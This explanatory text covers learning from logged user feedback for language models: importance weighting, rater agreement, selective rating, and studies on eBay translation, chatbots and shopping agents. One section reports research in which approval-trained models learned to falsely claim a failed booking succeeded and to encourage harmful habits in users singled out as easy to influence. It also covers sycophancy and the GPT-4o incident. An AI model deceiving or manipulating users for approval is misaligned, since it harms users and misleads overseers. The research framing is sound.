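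Clipping would keep unweighted training on a fixed log stable, but it would also prevent almost all the improvement. If training ignores a well-rated text once its probability is 20% above its propensity, the objective doesn't reward raising the probability of C above 6%.

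## How far do the human ratings themselves limit the result?

All the methods so far adjust how much each rating counts and take the ratings themselves as given. Suppose a developer cares about the quality q(y) of a text, but the recorded ratings average r(y) = q(y) + b(y), where b(y) is a systematic error. With correct propensities and overlap, the IPS estimate then averages

Σ π(y) × r(y) = Σ π(y) × q(y) + Σ π(y) × b(y)

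The importance-weighted estimate is unbiased for the recorded rating but not for the quality, because raters may overrate a text y by some average amount b(y). The ranking of the models stays correct if b(y) is the same for every text, but if it varies, training favours the overrated texts. Random rating errors that average zero for each text add variance but do not contribute to b(y).

In the three-reply example, suppose reply C gets its 0.9 rating by flattering readers and has a quality of only 0.3, while the ratings of A and B are accurate. Although IPS is the better estimator, training with it on a long log leads to a model that always writes C, so the model's quality is 0.3. Rating-weighted imitation stays close to the old system and reaches a quality of 0.50.

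### Star ratings on eBay

The eBay ratings introduced at the start came from shoppers on the company's Spanish site. When shoppers moved the mouse over a machine-translated product title, they saw the English original and a five-star scale for rating the translation, with no explanation of what each number of stars meant.

For *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of these titles again. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05), and the experts barely agreed with each other (Fleiss' κ of 0.12). Three other experts agreed with 42.3% of 2,000 shopper ratings, mostly the high ones. Shoppers gave one title for a packet of bean seeds an average of 1 star, while experts gave it 4.66. The shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the purchase rather than the title.

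The researchers then tried to improve a translation system that had not been trained on product titles. eBay's system had shown only its top translation, so they used the deterministic propensity matching objective, with self-normalisation within each batch. The table gives BLEU scores on test titles.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Matching objective with star ratings | 28.19 |
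| Matching objective with randomised ratings | 28.19 |
| Star ratings and a reward model | 28.41 |
| Imitation of all logged translations | 34.47 |
| Imitation of translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitation of a random subset of the same size | 34.16 |

The real ratings were no more useful than random ones. Imitating logged translations, which here included rewarding the system for resembling them, helped a lot, but imitating the five-star translations was not significantly better than imitating randomly chosen ones. The system evidently learned from seeing product titles rather than from the ratings.

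Adding a reward model did not help because its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the shoppers' star ratings. Training raised the predicted rating without raising BLEU because the reward model overrated translations with serious faults. Predictions from the same kind of reward model had a correlation of 0.88 with simulated ratings based on BLEU, so the shoppers' ratings were much harder to predict.

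Feedback from a search task worked better. When a shopper searches in Spanish, eBay translates the query into English, finds products and translates their titles back into Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, the query shows which Spanish words the shopper would use for the product. The researchers used about 164,000 clicks and rewarded the system for each word of its translation that matched the query. The share of query words in the translated titles rose to 68.1%, compared with 63.2% when the system was trained to imitate the same logged translations.

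BLEU rose only from 34.39 to 34.52, so most of the improvement over the original 28.38 again came from imitation. But unlike a star rating, which applies to one translation, a search query can be used to score any translation of the title, including new ones. The researchers could therefore sample translations from the current model and score them without importance weights.

### How well do raters agree?

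Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested whether more careful raters would help in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. University students judged 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen rated single translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared translations in pairs. Some items appeared twice to measure each rater's consistency. The table gives Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

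| Agreement | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after standardising each person's ratings | 0.28 | – |
| Between the most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Of each rater with their own earlier judgement | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Comparisons were no more reliable than ratings, contrary to the common assumption. Individual raters were more consistent when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude in their 2020 overview that five-point ratings are more reliable, based on figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. However, these figures cover only the 8 most consistent of 16 raters for ratings and the 5 most consistent of 14 for comparisons. When all raters are included, the two methods are about equally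 reliable.

Standardising subtracts each person's average from their ratings and divides by their standard deviation, which removes differences between strict and generous raters. This requires several ratings from the same person, but many users leave only one.

The students' ratings did improve a translation system. Its BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with a reward model trained on the five-point ratings, and to 27.8 with one trained on comparisons. But Kreutzer and colleagues also trained the reward models on 90,000 translations scored automatically against references, so the gains can't be attributed to the human ratings alone. Training directly on the logged ratings gave 27.5, and so did training on simulated ratings without human noise. This suggests that the small size of the log limited the result here more than disagreement between raters did.

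### Why large weights make noise worse

The IPS estimate multiplies each rating by its importance weight, so it also multiplies any mistake in the rating. In a log of 100 entries from the three-reply example, accidentally pressing thumbs down instead of thumbs up lowers the estimate by 0.0025 for reply A and by 0.12 for reply C. This is why the rating-noise term in the variance contains the squared weight. The log also rarely contains enough ratings of texts with large weights for mistakes to average out.

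Suppose a share ε of all thumbs are the wrong way round, whatever the text. The average recorded rating is then

ε + (1 − 2ε) × r(y)

If a fraction ε of the thumbs are wrong, at the same rate on every text, the best model stays the best, but the differences between models shrink to 1 − 2ε of their size. With 20% of the thumbs wrong, that factor is 0.6, and detecting a difference takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many ratings if the variance stays the same. This is feasible when the importance weights are moderate, but not when the log already needs millions of ratings. If readers make more mistakes on some texts than on others, for instance on confident answers to questions they can't check, more ratings do not correct the resulting bias.

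### Who leaves a rating?

Most people who read a reply never rate it. This creates a second propensity in addition to that of the text: the probability s(y, r) that a reader whose opinion of text y is r leaves a rating at all. If the old system showed N replies, an unbiased estimate of the value is

(1/N) × Σ wi × ri / s(yi, ri), summed over the rated replies only

The proof is the same as for IPS. A reader with opinion r appears among the raters with probability s(y, r), and dividing by s(y, r) cancels this factor.

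To use the formula, the developer has to know how many replies went unrated and the value of s for every combination of text and opinion, and each combination must have some chance of being rated. But s may depend on the opinions of people who did not state them. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply and 600 like it. If 1% of those who like it and 4% of those who dislike it leave a rating, the log contains 6 thumbs up and 16 thumbs down, an approval rate of 27%. Dividing by the response rates gives 6/0.01 = 600 and 16/0.04 = 400, which restores the true 60%. But the log would look the same if 27% of readers liked the reply and 2.2% left a rating regardless of opinion, so the developer cannot tell the two cases apart from the log alone.

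The developer can estimate s from the log only by assuming that, among similar users reading similar texts, whether a user rates a text does not depend on their opinion of it. Without this assumption, the developer needs new data, such as ratings from a random sample of users who nearly all agree to answer.

Selective rating also distorts the propensities of the texts. Suppose that people in the three-reply example rate C twice as often as A or B. C's share of the rated replies rises from 5% to 9.5%, and the IPS estimate averages 1.24 instead of 0.76. Self-normalisation reduces this to 0.81 in a long log. If all replies are equally likely to be rated, the response rate cancels out, however low it is.

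Users usually rate very few responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. The study also used a language model to look for praise or frustration in the developers' next messages. It found some in about 8% of turns, and about seven in eight of these were negative. *WildReward* (2026) reports a similar pattern in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where 17% of follow-up messages contained negative feedback and 82% contained no explicit feedback.

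The log's contents therefore depend on how people give feedback. Half of the eBay titles have five stars, Meta's heart reactions can only be positive, and follow-up messages are mostly complaints. In interviews for *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users' explicit ratings were more lenient than their comments and correlated only weakly with them. Han and colleagues avoid missing ratings by counting every message without a heart as a 0, but this changes the target from how satisfied people are to how often they will leave a heart.

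Praise can also come from users who want harmful responses. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, both in WildChat and in a log from a site where people test chatbots. On the testing site, many of these users were encouraging a model that had agreed to a harmful request. *WildReward* describes the opposite error, in which users complain about a correct refusal.

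Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this feedback with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. On a benchmark of difficult user questions, the first model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one log and to 24.3 with the other. The second model's score rose from −19.0 to −18.8 and 11.7, respectively. Some of the noise came from the labels, because the language model that sorted messages into praise, complaints and neither was right only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations.

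Who leaves ratings can also change. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They suggest that as models improve, simple failures may prompt fewer ratings, so personal and emotional conversations would make up more of the data. A response propensity estimated on last year's log may therefore be wrong for this year's.

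### When approval is the wrong target

Even if every user left a rating, the ratings might reward the wrong behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they updated the model on ratings of its newest replies.

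In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it acted as a therapist for people who wanted approval for harmful habits such as drug use, and it learned to encourage those habits. The starting model had safety training and almost never behaved this way, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

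The researchers then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. This happens because the objective averages ratings over prompts, so a model that can tell users apart raises the average by pleasing the 2%, without lowering its ratings from the other 98%.

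Mixing safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using a language model to identify and remove problematic conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments do not show how often real users would reward it. Accurate weights would not have prevented the harmful behaviour, because the replies came from the current model and there was no logging bias to correct.

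A fixed log may slow this process. The log contains few examples for IPS to reinforce if the old system rarely manipulated anyone, and training cannot build on the new model's replies over several rounds. A reward model removes some of this protection, because it can learn from the log that people like agreement and then give high scores to flattery more extreme than anything in the log.

Sharma and colleagues looked for real conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, making value judgements for them or scripting personal decisions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also higher when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but much lower when they had acted on Claude's words or judgement and often regretted it. These data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. On test prompts, a standard preference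 model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies neither encouraged nor discouraged these risky behaviours.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how training on preferences can penalize a factually correct answer because it contradicts the user. It adds that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what the user believes, not because they know less.

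OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is the best-documented case in a deployed product. OpenAI writes that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the changes in the update, including a new signal from thumbs data, together weakened that signal's influence. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It launched the update because its offline tests looked good and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

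The A/B test measured users' approval directly, so a perfect IPS estimate based on the same feedback would have supported the same decision.

### Logged feedback in working systems

Developers who train on real feedback have mostly not used importance weights. eBay's log had no useful propensities, because the system always showed its top translation. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used a more varied log. The team put more than 40 chatbots online, with buttons for voting on each reply, and collected about 45,000 pairs of user messages and replies.

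Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning, which predicts the total future reward of each possible next token. In principle this works with data from any logging policy, but the predictions can be badly wrong for tokens that the log does not cover. They therefore took the lowest of several predictions and penalised KL divergence from a pre-trained language model. The penalty keeps the replies realistic but does not correct for how often the 40 chatbots produced each one.

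Crowd workers then talked to the trained chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. Chatbots trained with the penalty did much better than those trained with ordinary Q-learning. The table shows the sum of the five ratings for chatbots trained on different signals and for the original language model.

| Training signal | Total rating |
|---|---|
| None (original language model) | 16.0 |
| Avoiding repetition | 15.5 |
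| Similarity to the user's words | 14.6 |
| Users' votes | 14.5 |
| Positive sentiment in users' messages | 14.4 |
| Laughter from users | 14.3 |

Jaques and colleagues conclude that votes were too rare to learn from and that implicit signals work better. The table supports this only weakly, since votes did about as well as sentiment and laughter, and the margins of error are around 2 points. None of the signals produced a chatbot that people rated above the original model.

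Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from a live shopping assistant run by the Chinese retailer JD.com. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two stages. The first used about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase and rewarded the model for ranking the purchased product highly. The second used about 7,400 replies to which the user had responded with a complaint, a correction or a new requirement. The model was trained without seeing this reaction to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that could see it.

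The share of test sessions in which the model ranked the purchased product first rose from 26.8% to 42.1%. The share of replies that resolved the user's complaint, as judged by another language model, rose from just over 54% to 60%. As with eBay's search queries, a purchase can be used to score any new list of recommendations, so training did not need importance weights to evaluate the model's new replies.

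But the purchases still depend on the logging policy. Customers are presumably more likely to buy what the old assistant recommended, so the reward favours those products. Zhang and colleagues describe no correction for this. They also tested the model on sessions from the same log, where recommending those products again would count as a success, and report no test with live customers.
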